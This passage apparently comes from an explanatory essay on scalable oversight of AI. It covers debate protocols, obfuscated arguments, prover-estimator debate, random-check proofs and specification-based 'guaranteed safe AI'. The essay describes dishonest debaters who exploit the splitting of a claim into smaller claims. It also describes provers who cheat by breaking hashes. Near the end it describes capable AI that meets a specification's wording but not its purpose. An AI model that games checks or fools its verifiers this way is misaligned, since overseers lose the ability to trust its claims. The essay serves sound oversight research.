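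People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow the oracle's answers to be random. Suppose an AI reviewing research on caffeine and learning claims that three quarters of human raters would find a serious flaw in one study. If the second debater objects, the judge polls raters and checks whether the share is close to three quarters. The proof assumes stability, meaning that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K·δ.

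The theorem shows that the number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the reasoning. With the constants in the published protocol, the number is about 20 million even when K is 1, which is too many to be practical.

The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and people with enough time would have to be able to check the full reasoning. Above all, one debater has to be honest. The theorem shows that honesty is a winning strategy, but it doesn't show that training will produce an honest debater. Chen and colleagues question the assumptions that one debater is honest and that both are equally able.

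Human judges can also make mistakes, while the classical theory assumes that a verifier carries out every check exactly, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Repeating a check helps only if the errors are independent. If a judge has a 1/2 chance of missing a mistake in each round, 20 independent rounds reduce the chance of missing it every time to 2⁻²⁰. But a judge who misses it because they misunderstand the subject will probably miss it in all 20 rounds.

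### Flaws that neither debater can find

The 2023 protocol requires the first debater to write out the whole argument. In an earlier form of debate, the debaters avoided this by splitting a claim into smaller claims and arguing about only one of them, but a dishonest debater can exploit this method.

Suppose the debaters are discussing a number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but neither debater can factor it. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and makes a separate claim that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater has to pick a range to dispute and will probably pick wrongly. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it also arose in debate experiments.

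In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the prover, Alice, splits the claim into smaller ones. The second debater, an estimator called Bob, gives a probability for each instead of choosing one to dispute. Alice then picks a smaller claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong. Human judgement settles the last round.

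If exactly one of ten ranges contains a factor, Bob can give each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true and still say that exactly one is false, which is consistent with the number not being prime. Alice can't profit from calling 90% too high or too low unless she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

The soundness theorem requires Bob to have somewhat more computing power than Alice. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from gaining much by making false claims. His strategy takes a limited number of steps, each of which may run Alice's program. With q smaller claims per round, the number of steps includes a factor of q·2^(3q), which is 128 for two claims and about ten billion for ten, so each round has to use very few smaller claims.

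An honest Alice can win against a Bob of any size, but she must be able to answer every smaller claim, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. Without stability, Bob can defeat a true argument by casting slight doubt on many of its parts. The protocol then rejects a true claim, but it is no more likely to accept a false one, because soundness doesn't depend on stability.

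The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about one four-millionth, while the final round can pay up to 1. Bob has to keep the gains from dishonesty well below this minimum, and the computation he needs grows with the square of the precision, so the guarantee is much more plausible for shallow arguments than for deep ones.

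An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers, now among its authors, found and fixed the error.

### One prover and random checks

Chen and colleagues show that a second AI isn't always necessary. They assume that changing a small share of the human answers, say 1%, doesn't change the result. The prover uses hashes to commit to a list of all the questions and answers, and gives a short argument that the conclusion follows from the list. The verifier then asks people a random sample of the questions.

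If more than 1% of the answers are false, 1,000 random checks have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing them all. If fewer are false, they can't affect the result. This version is an argument, so a prover who can break the hash function can cheat. Chen and colleagues also give an interactive proof that is sound against unlimited provers, but it takes many more rounds and much more of the verifier's time.

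The method doesn't work for reasoning in which a single wrong judgement changes the outcome. A contract with a misplaced comma that seriously changes its meaning might pass the random checks, whereas an honest debate opponent would point out the error.

### Proving the right thing

Soundness ensures only that an accepted claim is true as formally defined. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, and the verifier checks that the output is in ascending order. A program that always outputs an empty list passes. More rounds won't help, because the claim the verifier checks is true. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this, but nobody can write such a simple rule for "this plan won't harm anyone".

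*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues for building AI systems around explicit specifications. In its approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

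The world model doesn't have to be complete. For a warehouse robot, the specification might be that it never touches a person while moving. Its designers don't need to predict where people will walk if they assume that anyone may run in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. If the robot takes half a second to stop, it must start braking while the nearest person is at least 1.5 metres plus its own stopping distance away. This assumption makes the robot slower than necessary on most days, but the guarantee covers every path a person could take at or below that speed.

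The case for this approach is strongest when the AI is more capable than its overseers. People can debate a written specification before the system runs, but nobody can read a model's intentions from its parameters. An untrusted AI could search for the proof that the system meets the specification, because a simple program can check that proof.

The obvious criticism is that the proof covers only the model of the world. If a box falls from a shelf and knocks someone into the robot at 6 metres a second, the proof is still correct, but the person gets hurt. The framework requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Engineers can come close to meeting this requirement in a fenced warehouse. For an AI that advises millions of people, the model would have to include how they react to its advice, and the specification would have to define harm. A capable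 AI is also more likely than a weak one to find actions that satisfy the wording of a specification but not its purpose, especially if training rewards it for passing the check.

The verifier can be wrong too. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) describes the regress that follows from asking who checks the verifier, and points out that a verifier that checks itself could contain an error that makes it wrongly report that it is correct. People can confirm that a program as short as Freivalds' test is correct by reading its code, but they have no similar way to confirm that a world model has left nothing out.

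The criticism is much weaker against narrow specifications. A proof that an AI agent's software can never send data outside a company's network would be valuable even if nobody could define harm in general. Debate doesn't need a complete written specification because it asks people about individual steps, but its guarantee then depends on whether they judge those steps correctly.
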